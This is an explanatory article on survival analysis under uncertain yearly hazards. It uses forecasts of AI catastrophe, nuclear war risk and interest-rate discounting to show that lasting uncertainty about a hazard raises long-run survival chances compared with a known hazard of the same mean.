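# From a yearly risk of AI catastrophe to the chance of long-run survival when the yearly risk is uncertain

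## What a yearly risk of AI catastrophe means

A yearly risk of AI catastrophe is the probability that artificial intelligence causes an irreversible disaster for humanity in a given year, if none has happened before. Forecasters, economists and people who draft regulation use such figures, and readers often ask what they imply for the next century. The usual method is to raise the chance of getting through one year to the power of the number of years, which assumes that the yearly risk is known. But one forecaster may give 2 percent a year because they are confident in that figure, while another may give it as an average because they think the risk could as easily be close to zero as close to 4 percent.

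Published estimates cover different periods. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton put the chance that advanced AI ends humanity within 30 years at 10 to 20 percent, according to *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* in The Business Times. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, uses shorter periods. *How to pace the US frontier*, by its members Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), lists ways for the United States to slow the development of the most capable systems. One is a cap on the existential risk that each company may run, for example 1 percent a month, as the economist Li Gan (2026) reports in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The group's worked example puts a 75 percent probability on catastrophe over a "takeoff" of about 18 months, which runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outdoes top human experts at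 virtually all cognitive tasks. Comparing these figures requires converting them to a common period and, before that, agreeing on which event they describe.

### An event that can happen only once

In Gan's model, the catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), calls this loss "absorbing", a term from probability theory for a state that cannot be left once entered. Philosophers usually consider a wider class of events. In *Existential Risk*, Nick Bostrom counts a risk as existential if it threatens to end intelligent life from Earth prematurely or permanently destroy most of its potential.

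The word "premature" matters because, as Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, and an extinction as late as physics allows would not be a catastrophe in a sense that bears on decisions. For the same reason, the useful quantity is the chance of surviving a set period, such as the next century, rather than the chance of lasting forever.

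Bostrom's earlier paper *Existential Risks* separates endurable disasters, which people recover from or learn to cope with, from terminal ones, which destroy their victims or cripple them irreversibly. The arithmetic below applies only to terminal disasters, because they can happen at most once. An endurable AI accident can happen three times in a decade, so an analyst would describe it by how often it occurs. A safe year is one without a terminal catastrophe, though it may still contain serious accidents.

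### Hazard and survival

The yearly hazard is the probability that the catastrophe happens in a given year, given that it has not happened before. The condition is needed because the catastrophe can happen only once, so the tenth year carries a risk only if the first nine passed safely. Demographers have long used the same quantity for human deaths, under the name "force of mortality". According to *How long are you going to live?*, a page on the Understanding Uncertainty website that Cambridge statisticians ran, a man of 60 has a 1 percent chance of dying before his next birthday and a man of 85 has an 11 percent chance. The 11 percent applies only to men who have reached 85. A man who is now 60 has a lower chance of dying at 85, because he may die sooner.

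Cumulative survival is the probability that no catastrophe happens in any year up to a stated date. If the hazards are known, and $h_1$ is the hazard in the first year, $h_2$ in the second and so on, then the chance of surviving $n$ years is the product of the chances of surviving each:

$$S_n = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_n)$$

The formula also works for months. In Gan's example, the hazard is 1 percent a month for a year. The chance of surviving one month is 0.99, and the chance of surviving all twelve is 0.99 to the twelfth power, or about 0.886, so the probability of catastrophe within the year is 11.4 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because the later months carry a risk only if the earlier ones passed safely.

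A second route to nearly the same answer uses the cumulative hazard, written $H$, which is simply the sum of the hazards over the period. Here it is twelve times 0.01, or 0.12. For a known hazard, survival is $e^{-H}$, where $e$ is the number 2.718..., and $e^{-0.12}$ is 0.887. The two routes agree because $1-h$ and $e^{-h}$ are almost equal when $h$ is small, and because multiplying powers of $e$ amounts to adding their exponents. The remaining gap comes from treating time in monthly steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) gives the continuous version, in which the hazard is a rate at each instant and the exponential formula is exact:

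$$S(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t \alpha(\tau)\,d\tau\right)$$

Here $\alpha(\tau)$ is the hazard rate at time $\tau$, and the integral does the work of the sum.

The cumulative hazard, $H$, is not a probability and can exceed 1. The AI Futures Project's 75 percent chance of catastrophe leaves a one-quarter chance of survival, so $H$ is $\ln 4$, or about 1.386. If safety research halved the hazard at every moment of that takeoff, $H$ would also halve, to 0.693, but the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 50 percent. Modellers prefer to work with hazards and convert to probabilities at the end because hazards, unlike probabilities of catastrophe over long periods, can be added and halved directly.

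The simplest assumption is that the hazard never changes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) uses this assumption to describe how often AI systems complete long tasks. It treats a task as a series of steps, any of which can end the attempt, so a longer task has more chances to fail. The same picture suits yearly risk, with years in place of steps. If the constant hazard is known, the chance of surviving another year is the same after fifty safe years as it was at the start, a property statisticians call memorylessness. Someone who knows that the hazard is 2 percent and will stay there learns nothing more about it from the years that pass.

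The product formula works even if the yearly risk changes over time, as long as the risk in each year is known. It can therefore accommodate a "time of perils", the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will soon fall permanently to a very low level. A yearly figure can obscure that some of the danger comes from the transition to more powerful systems, however long that takes, rather than from the passing of time.

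### Chance and ignorance

Even if we knew that the yearly risk of AI catastrophe was exactly 2 percent, we would still be uncertain whether one would happen this year, because that depends on chance. If we don't know whether the risk is 2 percent or 0.2 percent, we have a second uncertainty, which comes from ignorance.

Nuclear engineers have used this distinction for decades because they also have to estimate the risk of accidents that rarely happen. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) call the two kinds of uncertainty aleatory and epistemic in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, a manual on probabilistic risk assessment for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Aleatory uncertainty comes from the randomness of events such as component failures. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what analysts know about the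 plant and how to model it. An NRC training lecture, *Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, illustrates both with a relief valve. The number of times the valve will operate before it fails is random, which is aleatory uncertainty, and analysts also have epistemic uncertainty about its true failure rate.

Records of past failures reduce the ignorance by an amount that depends on how many failures they contain. The NRC lecture lists 3 failures in 713 trials for one type of valve and 214 failures in 75,452 trials for emergency diesel generators. The raw rates are similar, at about 0.4 and 0.3 percent, but an engineer can rely on the generator rate far more. For AI catastrophe the record holds no failures, and the first would end the record. Gan's paper describes the numbers in its scenario as judgments, not estimates. So a yearly figure for AI risk always reflects a good deal of ignorance, even when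 its author gives it to a decimal place.

One can object that the distinction between chance and ignorance is not a fact about the world. According to the NRC lecture, all uncertainty is ignorance on a strictly subjective view of probability, and where an analyst draws the line depends on the model. For example, whether a crack spreads through a weld depends on the metal at that spot. An engineer who samples welds at random may treat the condition of the metal as chance, while an engineer with one particular weld in mind will treat it as something to find out. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) classify an uncertainty as ignorance if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model. They add that the more important reason to sort uncertainties correctly is that ignorance can make random events depend on one another. For long-run survival,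 it matters more whether the same unknown affects every year than whether we call it chance or ignorance.

### How a shared unknown links separate years

The data scientist Allen Downey explains the link in *Hazard and Survival* with two coin-tossing devices, one fair and one faulty. The faulty device tosses heads either 60 percent or 40 percent of the time, but nobody knows which, and the two are equally likely. Both devices therefore have a 50 percent chance of heads on a single toss. The fair device has a 25 percent chance of two heads in a row. The faulty one has a 36 percent chance if it favours heads and a 16 percent chance if it favours tails, which gives an average of 26 percent.

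No toss of the faulty device affects any other, so a person who knew its bias could correctly calculate the chance of a series of results by multiplying the chances for each toss. The tosses are therefore independent given the bias. They are not independent for a person who does not know the bias, because the first toss is evidence about the bias, which also affects the second. Howard (1988) concludes in *Uncertainty about Probability* that seeing a head must raise the probability one gives to another head, unless one is absolutely sure the coin is fair. Similarly, years can be independent given the yearly hazard of AI catastrophe and still be dependent for anyone who has to estimate that hazard.

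This effect, which plant engineers call the state-of-knowledge correlation, can be large. Drouin and colleagues work through a case with two identical valves, in which the system fails only if both valves fail to open. Each valve has an average failure probability of 1.5 in a thousand. Treating the two failures as unrelated and multiplying their probabilities gives a system failure probability of about 2.3 in a million. But the engineers estimated both probabilities from the same data, so if the true rate is higher than they estimated, it is higher for both valves. Allowing for this raises the system failure probability to 6 in a million, about 2.7 times as much, even though the valves themselves have not changed.

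Events can also depend on each other because one causes another. If a narrow escape from disaster frightened governments into strict controls, one year's events would lower the next year's hazard. If thieves stole a dangerous model, the hazard might go up and stay up. Such changes in the world would link the years even for an observer who knew every hazard as it arose. Pedroni and Zio, in *Uncertainty analysis in fault tree models with dependent basic events*, distinguish this "objective" dependence from "state-of-knowledge" dependence, which comes from shared ignorance. In the six-event model they studied, both made a significant difference to the probability of failure, but causal or other objective dependence, where present, was likely to far outweigh the effect of shared ignorance. Real forecasts for AI should therefore not assume that shared ignorance is the only link between years,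 or even the larger one. An example with no causal link, however, helps to show the effect of shared ignorance by itself.

### Two forecasts of 2 percent

In case A, the hazard is known to be 2 percent a year. In case B, it is either 0.1 percent or 3.9 percent a year, with equal probability, and nobody knows which. Case B is an example of lasting uncertainty because the true hazard never changes, so either every year is low-risk or every year is high-risk.

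The prior is the set of probabilities that someone gives to the possible hazards before seeing how any year turns out. In case B, each possible hazard has a prior probability of one half. The expected hazard is the average of the possible hazards, weighted by their probabilities. In case B it is 2 percent, the same as the known hazard in case A.

The chance of surviving the first year in case A is 98 percent. In case B it is 99.9 percent if the hazard is low and 96.1 percent if it is high, so for someone who does not know which, it is

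$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.999) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.961) = 0.98$$

Uncertainty about the hazard does not change the chance of surviving one year if the expected hazard stays the same. This is true even when the possible hazards are not spread evenly around 2 percent. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the hazard is 0.1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is 19.1 percent. The expected hazard is still 2 percent and the chance of surviving one year is still 98 percent, although the most probable hazard, which is also the median, is one-twentieth of the mean. Howard shows that this holds generally. For a single occurrence, with no further information to come, consistency requires using the mean of the possible probabilities, and using the median, as some people recommend, is a mistake. The same applies to any decision made on those terms. An insurer covering the catastrophe for one year only should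 charge the same premium in case A as in case B.

A single probability fully describes the first try but only partly describes a series of tries, because early results can give information about later ones. *Probability, knowledge, and meta-probability* describes gambling machines for which the chance that the first coin pays out is 45 percent in either of two situations. In one of them, the gambler does not know whether the machine pays nine times in ten or never, so it is worth spending a few coins to find out. Howard's general rule is that the probability of a given number of occurrences in $n$ trials depends on the first $n$ moments of the distribution, which are the averages of the unknown probability, of its square, and so on up to its $n$th power, so with one trial only the plain average matters.

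Over a longer period, the spread of the possible hazards might still matter little. Structural engineers have a similar problem with earthquakes, because a building's unknown weaknesses stay the same from year to year, which breaks the usual assumption that events are independent. Beck, Bosse and Rodrigues (2022) note in *On the ergodicity assumption in Performance-Based engineering* that earlier work found the resulting errors negligible when collapses in any one year are rare enough. Hazards of 0.1 and 3.9 percent also look small, but here the period is a century or more. If both cases start with the same 98 percent chance of surviving the first year, do they also have the same chance of surviving a hundred years, and if not, which has the better chance?

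## Calculating survival when the yearly risk is unknown but lasting

The chance of surviving a century is 46 percent in case B and 13 percent in case A. The difference comes entirely from the lasting uncertainty in case B.

### Averaging the survival chances

To find the chance of survival, start by listing the possible hazards and giving each a probability. For each hazard, work out the chance of surviving the whole period as if that hazard were known. Then average those chances, weighting each by the probability of its hazard. If the possible hazards are $p_1, p_2, \ldots$ and their probabilities are $w_1, w_2, \ldots$, the chance of surviving $n$ years is

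$$S_n = w_1(1-p_1)^n + w_2(1-p_2)^n + \cdots$$

In case B, the chance of surviving a century is $0.999^{100}$, or 90.5 percent, if the hazard is 0.1 percent, and $0.961^{100}$, or 1.9 percent, if the hazard is 3.9 percent. The two hazards are equally likely, so the overall chance of survival is the average, 46.2 percent.

It is tempting to average the hazards first, which gives 2 percent, and then to raise 0.98 to the hundredth power. But that produces 13.3 percent, which is the answer to case A. The shortcut is harmless for a single year and gets worse as the period grows:

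| Years | Case A: hazard known to be 2% | If the hazard is 0.1% | If the hazard is 3.9% | Case B: either, equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99.9% | 96.1% | 98% |
| 10 | 82% | 99.0% | 67.2% | 83% |
| 100 | 13% | 90.5% | 1.9% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 2 in a billion | 36.8% | practically zero | 18% |

Over ten years, the chance of survival is nearly the same in both cases. Over a thousand years, survival is almost impossible in case A, while in case B its chance is slightly more than one in six.

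Some forecasters combine probabilities with a geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. A comment on *Dissolving AI Risk*, a forum essay about uncertain inputs to AI forecasts, gives an example where this fails. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose between two biased coins, one that lands heads 99 percent of the time and one that does so 1 percent of the time, and then tosses the chosen coin. The chance of heads is 50 percent, which is the ordinary average. The geometric mean is about 10 percent for heads and about 10 percent for tails, so the two chances don't add up to 100 percent.

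Averaging the hazards is the same mistake in another form. For a known cumulative hazard $H$, the chance of survival is $e^{-H}$, so averaging the cumulative hazards is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the survival chances. In case B, the geometric mean of 90.5 percent and 1.9 percent is 13 percent, almost exactly the figure for case A.

### Why not knowing can only raise the answer

Case B is an example of a general result. Whatever the possible hazards, lasting uncertainty about them never gives a lower chance of survival than a known hazard with the same mean. The proof uses only the shape of the curve that relates survival to the hazard.

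Let $p$ be the unknown hazard and $m$ its mean. The chance of surviving $n$ years at hazard $p$ is $(1-p)^n$, and the second derivative of this expression is $n(n-1)(1-p)^{n-2}$. That is never negative for a hazard between 0 and 1, so the curve is convex, which means that it bends upwards. A convex curve never dips below any of its tangents. The tangent at the mean hazard therefore gives

$$(1-p)^n \ge (1-m)^n - n(1-m)^{n-1}(p-m)$$

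Now average both sides over the possible hazards. The average of $p-m$ is zero, because $m$ is the mean, so the last term disappears and leaves

$$E[(1-p)^n] \ge (1-E[p])^n$$

where $E$ stands for the average over the prior. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages of convex functions. For one year the curve is a straight line and the two sides are equal. For two years or more, the left side is larger unless the hazard is known.

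The running example shows the bend. Over a century, lowering a known hazard from 2 percent to 0.1 percent raises the chance of survival by 77 percentage points. Raising the hazard from 2 percent to 3.9 percent lowers the chance of survival by only 11 points, because that chance is already down to about 13 percent at a 2 percent hazard.

The size of the gap depends at first on the variance of the hazard, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Over two years the gap is exactly the variance. In case B each possible hazard is 1.9 percentage points from the mean, so the variance is 0.019 squared, or 0.000361, and the chance of surviving two years rises from 96.04 to 96.08 percent. Over $n$ years, as long as catastrophe remains unlikely, the gap is approximately

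$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

The fraction is the number of pairs of years. Because both years in a pair share the same unknown hazard, each pair adds the variance of that hazard to the chance of survival. Ten years contain 45 pairs, so the formula gives a gap of 1.6 percentage points, close to the true gap of 1.4. A century contains 4,950 pairs, so the formula gives a gap of 179 percentage points, which is impossible. The formula is useful only for showing that, early on, the gap is tiny but grows with the square of time.

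Links between years raise the chance of survival because every year must go well, and a low shared hazard makes all of them safer at once. When one success would be enough, as with the nuclear engineers' two valves, links lower the chance of success because a high shared failure rate can make all the backups fail together.

The inequality also matters when converting a long-run forecast into a yearly one. Hinton's 10 to 20 percent within 30 years corresponds to a known hazard of about 0.35 to 0.74 percent a year. If part of Hinton's uncertainty is about a lasting hazard, the same estimate implies a higher expected hazard for the first year. In case B, the chance of surviving a century is 46 percent. A reader who knew only that figure and assumed a constant known hazard would calculate a risk of 0.77 percent a year, but the first-year risk is 2 percent. Estimating next year's risk from a long-run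 forecast therefore also requires knowing how uncertain the forecaster is about the hazard.

### Spreading the prior over a range of hazards

A prior over a range of hazards is more natural than one over two values, since few people who are unsure about AI risk think only two values are possible. The sum then becomes an integral, which has a simple answer for two families of priors.

The beta distribution covers hazards between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and its density at hazard $p$ is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$. The mean is $a/(a+b)$, and for a given mean the distribution becomes narrower as $a$ and $b$ grow. Surviving $n$ years has probability $(1-p)^n$ at hazard $p$, and multiplying the density by this just turns $b$ into $b+n$. The average is therefore a ratio of two beta functions, which are the constants that make such densities add up to 1, and the ratio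 reduces to a product:

$$S_n = \frac{B(a,\,b+n)}{B(a,\,b)} = \frac{b}{a+b}\cdot\frac{b+1}{a+b+1}\cdots\frac{b+n-1}{a+b+n-1}$$

Each factor is the chance of surviving one more year, and the factors rise towards 1 because each safe year lowers the expected hazard.

Suppose $a=1$ and $b=49$. The mean hazard is then 1/50, or 2 percent, as in the running example. The density is highest at zero and falls steadily from there. Half of the probability lies below a hazard of 1.4 percent, and about 8 percent of it lies above 5 percent. With $a=1$, almost everything in the product cancels, because the top of each fraction equals the bottom of the one before, and what remains is

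$$S_n = \frac{49}{49+n}$$

The chance of surviving the first year is 49/50, or 98 percent. It falls to 49/149, or 33 percent, over a century and to 49/1049, or 4.7 percent, over a thousand years. These long-run chances are lower than in case B but far higher than with a known yearly risk of 2 percent.

Fader and Hardie (2007), in *How to Project Customer Retention*, tested the formula by predicting how long subscribers would stay with a company. In their model, each customer has a fixed probability of cancelling at the end of every period, and that probability varies among customers according to a beta distribution. They fitted the model to seven years of data for two groups of customers and predicted how many would remain after twelve years. The predictions were too high by 4 percent for the first group and 2 percent for the second. Predictions from an exponential curve, which roughly amounts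 to giving every customer the same known risk, were too low by 30 percent for the first group and 54 percent for the second.

The success shows that a single average risk can be badly misleading when the real risks are fixed but differ between customers. It does not show which beta distribution suits AI. A company can fit $a$ and $b$ to the departures of thousands of customers, but humanity is a single case in which the catastrophe has not happened yet. For AI, the distribution therefore describes what a forecaster believes about one hazard, although the arithmetic is the same.

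The gamma distribution does the same job when time is continuous and the hazard is a rate. It is convenient to describe it by its mean $m$ and a shape parameter $k$. The variance is $m^2/k$, so a large $k$ means that the forecaster is nearly sure of the hazard. At a known rate $\lambda$, survival to time $t$ has probability $e^{-\lambda t}$. The gamma density contains the factor $e^{-\lambda k/m}$, and the two exponentials combine into one, which leaves another integral of the same kind. The result is

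$$S(t) = \left(1+\frac{mt}{k}\right)^{-k}$$

With a mean hazard of 2 percent a year, the chance of surviving a century is 33 percent when $k=1$ and 16 percent when $k=10$. As $k$ grows without limit, the formula approaches $e^{-mt}$, the continuous version of case A, which gives 13.5 percent.

The case $k=1$ is known from research on impatience. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, asked how much a future reward is worth if something may prevent its arrival. If the hazard is known and constant, the value should fall exponentially with the delay. But people's choices over short delays look as if the hazard falls with time, and Sozou showed that uncertainty about a constant hazard can produce that pattern. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, used the result to train AI agents. They repeat Sozou's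 derivation, in which an exponential prior (a gamma prior with $k=1$) gives a survival curve of $1/(1+kt)$. The $k$ in their formula is the mean hazard, not the shape of the gamma prior.

An example from Fedus and colleagues illustrates the curve. A stranger offers someone a million dollars now or 1.1 million tomorrow, and many people would take the million now. If the choice were between a million in 365 days and 1.1 million in 366, many would wait the extra day. A stranger whose promise is still good after a year is probably reliable, so another day adds little risk.

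The gamma formula also works if the hazard rises and falls on a known schedule, as long as only its overall level is unknown. Finkelstein and Esaulova (2005) give this version in *Asymptotic behavior of mixture failure rates*, replacing $mt$ with the expected cumulative hazard. If the expected cumulative hazard is 2 and $k=1$, the chance of survival is one in three, whether the danger is spread evenly over a century or falls mostly in its first decade.

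### A century without nuclear war

People have long forecast the yearly risk of nuclear war, and commentators often extend these forecasts to longer periods with the shortcut of compounding a single yearly risk. Experts who put the risk at about 1 percent for the coming year seem to imply a chance of more than 50 percent within a century, since $1-0.99^{100}$ is 63 percent. Humanity could survive a nuclear war, but the same formulas give the chance of avoiding one for a century.

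One blogger pointed out that this treats a forecast like the bias of a coin that the forecaster knows exactly. The blogger contrasted it with an exchangeable model, in which the probability of a series of war years and peaceful years depends on how many there are of each, not their order. A fixed but unknown hazard produces an exchangeable model.

The blogger chose a starting risk of 5 percent a year to make the contrast plain. At that risk, the fixed-coin model gives a 0.6 percent chance of avoiding nuclear war for a century, while the model with an uncertain hazard gives 17 percent. A beta prior with $a=1$ and $b=19$, which also has a mean of 5 percent, gives 19/119, or 16 percent, so the blogger's result doesn't require an unusual prior.

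With inputs that the blogger considered more realistic, the chance of nuclear war within a century is 76 percent in the fixed-coin model, which corresponds to a risk of about 1.4 percent a year. It is 57 percent in the model that accounts for uncertainty about the yearly risk. Accounting for that uncertainty lowers the forecast substantially, but nuclear war remains more likely than not.

The blogger called exchangeable models a good first step that more complicated models might replace. Exchangeable models let the forecaster learn about the hazard but still assume that it never changes, which is less plausible over a century than over a decade. The blogger also thought the fixed-coin calculation was a fair approximation when forecasting the next century from much more than a century of data. With that much data, the forecaster has little uncertainty about the hazard to average over.

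### Why the lowest hazards dominate

In case B, the possibility of a 3.9 percent hazard supplies less than one of the 46 percentage points of survival at a century. Its contribution, relative to that of the 0.1 percent hazard, halves about every 18 years. The same thing happens with any list of fixed hazards. Call the lowest one $p_1$ and its prior probability $w_1$, and take that term outside the sum:

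$$S_n = w_1(1-p_1)^n\left[1+\frac{w_2}{w_1}\left(\frac{1-p_2}{1-p_1}\right)^n+\cdots\right]$$

Each fraction raised to the power $n$ is less than 1, so as $n$ grows, every term after the first approaches 0 and the bracket approaches 1. The chance of long-run survival is therefore close to $w_1(1-p_1)^n$. This is $w_1$ times what it would be if the yearly risk were known to be $p_1$, and that factor stays the same however long the period. In case B, $w_1$ is one half.

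Shulman (2022), in *Comment on 'The discount rate is not zero'*, used this reasoning against a forum essay's pessimism about the far future. *The discount rate is not zero* argues that the yearly risk of catastrophe will never fall to zero, and estimates that humanity can expect to last another 8,200 years. Shulman replied that the high-risk possibilities drop out of the calculation after a short period, leaving a constant penalty for the chance that the risk is high. Very long-run survival then depends mainly on how likely it is that the yearly risk is low.

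Small changes to the prior can therefore greatly change the chance of long-run survival. *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a comment on a model of humanity's future, considers a known risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. That risk leaves a chance of about $10^{-43}$ of surviving a million years, and the comment objects that this practically assumes that a long-lived technological civilisation is impossible. Suppose a forecaster instead gives 99 percent probability to that risk and 1 percent to a yearly risk of one in a billion. The expected yearly risk barely changes, but the chance of surviving a million years rises to almost 1 percent.

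For more ordinary disagreements, the lowest hazard can take a long time to dominate. *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that someone who finds two estimates of extinction risk equally credible, 0.1 percent a year from the economist Nicholas Stern and a figure at least ten times lower from the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, should end up much closer to Ng. If Ng's figure is taken as 0.01 percent, the average chance of surviving 1,000 years is 64 percent. A known hazard of 0.045 percent a year would give the same chance, and that is not far below the midpoint of the two estimates, 0.055 percent. Over 10,000 years the average chance is 18 percent, equivalent to a known hazard of 0.017 percent. So the argument holds over many thousands of years, but over a few centuries both estimates still affect the result.

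With a continuous prior, there may be no single lowest hazard that determines long-run survival. Finkelstein and Esaulova prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the long-run failure rate of a mixed population depends only on how the possible hazards are distributed near their minimum. If the minimum is above zero and each hazard is constant, the overall rate approaches that minimum. If the hazards reach down to zero, survival falls roughly as a power of time, which is much slower than an exponential. With $a=1$ and $b=49$, survival is 4.7 percent at 1,000 years and 0.5 percent at 10,000, so a period ten times as long has about a tenth of the chance of survival. This slower decline makes long-run survival more likely, but the chance is hard to forecast because it depends on the part of the prior that forecasters are least able to check.

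Tarsney warns in *Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* against reading an averaged survival curve of this kind as a sign that the world is becoming safer, even though it looks like one. Tarsney's model includes a fixed yearly chance of events that would cancel the long-run effects of what people do today. Uncertainty about that chance makes the first such event less likely in later years than in earlier ones, even though the chance itself never changes. Tarsney adds that this uncertainty can't have the same effect as every real change in the risk, such as a sharp drop once people began to settle other star systems.

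### When survival levels off above zero

The chance of survival may fall slowly and still tend to zero. If the yearly hazard $p$ is fixed, the chance of surviving $n$ years, $(1-p)^n$, tends to zero as $n$ grows unless $p$ is exactly zero, in which case it stays at 1. The chance of surviving forever is therefore the prior probability that the hazard is zero. Beta and gamma priors allow hazards arbitrarily close to zero but give no probability to zero itself, so under them the chance of survival always tends to zero.

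A reader of *The discount rate is not zero* illustrated the contrast with two cases of a hypothetical danger. In the first, there is a one-in-$n$ chance that the danger is real and brings a yearly risk of $1/m$, and otherwise it brings none. In the second, the yearly risk is certainly $1/(mn)$. The expected yearly risk is the same in both cases, and is 0.1 percent if $n=10$ and $m=100$. With those values, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is 90 percent in the first case, and it never falls below that over longer periods. In the second case, it is about 1 in 22,000.

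A hazard that starts above zero can also leave a chance of surviving forever if it falls quickly enough. *Survival Strategies* (2008) gives a class of examples in which the risk shrinks by a constant proportion each year. If each year's cumulative hazard is 60 percent of the previous year's, the total over all future time equals 2.5 years at the starting level. With a starting risk of 2 percent a year, the chance of surviving forever is 95 percent. If the ratio is instead 99 percent, the total equals 100 years at the starting level and the chance is 13 percent.

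As long as no single year is certain to bring catastrophe, a known series of yearly hazards leaves a positive chance of surviving forever exactly when their sum, the cumulative hazard, is finite. Hazards that fall towards zero can still have an infinite sum. Suppose the hazard is 2 percent in the first year, half of that in the second, a third in the third and so on. The sum grows without limit, and the chance of survival slowly falls to zero. If the hazard instead falls with the square of time, to a quarter of its first-year value in the second year and a ninth in the third, the sum approaches about 3.3 percent and the chance of surviving forever is about 97 percent.

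A forecaster who is uncertain about the hazard can list possible paths it could take through time instead of fixed values, compute survival along each path and average the results as before. The average levels off above zero only if the prior gives some probability to a path whose cumulative hazard is finite. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests that a 5 or 10 percent probability that something will ensure humanity's long-term survival would be reasonable. If so, the chance of survival would never fall far below that level, even if every other path led to certain extinction.

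### The same result for interest rates

Economists reached the same mathematics by asking what a benefit in the distant future is worth today. They reduce its value by an interest rate for every year of delay. Over centuries, this makes even enormous benefits nearly worthless, and the result depends heavily on a rate that nobody can predict. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, showed that uncertainty about the rate changes the calculation.

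Weitzman begins with a set of scenarios, each with a probability and a path for the interest rate. The discount factor in a scenario is today's value of a dollar paid at time $t$, which is $e^{-rt}$ if the rate $r$ is constant. Weitzman averages these factors across the scenarios, with their probabilities as weights:

$$A(t) = \sum_j p_j\, e^{-r_j t}$$

Here $p_j$ is the probability of scenario $j$. The formula is the one for survival under an unknown hazard, with an interest rate in place of the hazard. Weitzman then derives the rate at which the average $A(t)$ falls at each moment. This rate is an average of the scenarios' rates, with each scenario weighted by its probability times its discount factor. As time passes, the discount factors of the high-rate scenarios shrink fastest, so those scenarios lose weight and the overall rate declines toward the lowest rate in any scenario.

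For example, suppose the interest rate is equally likely to be 1 or 7 percent. A dollar due in a century is worth 37 cents today at 1 percent and about a tenth of a cent at 7 percent, so on average it is worth 18 cents. At the average rate of 4 percent, it would be worth less than 2 cents. Weitzman concluded that plans for problems such as climate change should lean towards what would be best if interest rates turned out to be low.

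One objection to the interest-rate version does not apply to survival. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of *The discount rate is not zero*, Weitzman gave no fundamental justification for averaging the discount factors, which amounts to judging a project by its expected value today. In 2004 the economist Christian Gollier pointed out that judging it by its expected value at the future date gives the opposite result, with the rate rising towards the highest possible one. Most participants in the long debate that followed accept something like Weitzman's conclusion, according to the same passage, but disagree about the reasons and the exact conditions. Survival involves no such choice, because by the ordinary rules of probability the chance of surviving a century is the average of the chances under each possible hazard.

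In both cases, the differences between the scenarios also have to last. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000), which used two centuries of US interest rates to measure the size of the effect, finds that lower rates should be used for the distant future when uncertainty about the rate is persistent, meaning that the rate in one period is highly correlated with the rate in later ones. Weitzman also considered rates that drift back very slowly towards a common average. The result would then hold for centuries but fail over millennia, because a scenario that starts with a low rate would not keep it. If the unknown part of the yearly risk of AI catastrophe likewise faded after a few decades, a low initial risk would protect humanity for those decades but not for a thousand years.

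## Deciding how much of the uncertainty lasts from year to year

In case B, where the hazard stays the same every year, the chance of surviving a century is 46 percent. If the hazard were drawn independently each year from the same two values, the chance would be 13 percent.

### Why fresh variation drops out

Suppose a hidden flip of a fair coin each January sets that year's hazard at either 0.1 percent or 3.9 percent. For any single year, a forecaster is as uncertain about the hazard as in case B.

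Let $h_t$ be the hazard in year $t$, and suppose that the hazards of different years are independent and all have the same known mean $m$. Someone who could see the coin would multiply the chances of surviving each year. Someone who can't see it has to average that product over all the ways the coin could land. For independent quantities, the average of a product equals the product of the averages, so

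$$E[(1-h_1)\cdots(1-h_n)] = E[1-h_1]\cdots E[1-h_n] = (1-m)^n$$

This is the same answer as for a hazard known to be $m$, so only the mean matters. Even if each year had a 49-in-50 chance of being perfectly safe and a 1-in-50 chance of certain catastrophe, the chance of surviving a century would still be 13 percent. The proof fails in case B because every factor contains the same unknown hazard, so the factors are not independent.

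The proof also requires a known mean. A forecaster who doesn't know the mean has lasting uncertainty about it, however much the hazard varies from year to year. For each possible mean, the forecaster calculates the chance of survival using that mean as every year's hazard, then averages those chances. Suppose the mean is either 1 or 3 percent, with equal probability, and each year's hazard is 0.9 percentage points above or below it at random. A single year's hazard can be as low as 0.1 percent or as high as 3.9 percent, as in case B, but the chance of surviving a century is the average of $0.99^{100}$ and $0.97^{100}$, or 21 percent.

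### Hazards that last for decades

Between these extremes, the hazard could stay the same for a spell of years and then change. The table uses the hazards from case B, with a new coin toss at the start of each spell. For ten-year spells, the chance of surviving one spell is the average of $0.999^{10}$ and $0.961^{10}$, or 83.1 percent, and a century contains ten such spells.

| How long each hazard lasts | Pairs of years that share a hazard | Chance of surviving 100 years |
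|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0 | 13% |
| 10 years | 450 | 16% |
| 25 years | 1,200 | 20% |
| 50 years | 2,450 | 30% |
| The whole century | 4,950 | 46% |

The gain over 13 percent is roughly proportional to the number of pairs of years that share a hazard. Spells of ten years therefore add little, and the uncertainty has to last for decades before it makes much difference. Even at the high hazard of 3.9 percent, a catastrophe takes about 26 years on average, so most ten-year spells end safely.

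Real hazards would probably drift instead of changing all at once. *Discounting the Distant Future* has a model of drifting interest rates that shows how much the speed of the drift matters. It splits the rate in year $t$ into a permanent part $\eta$ and a transitory part $\varepsilon_t$:

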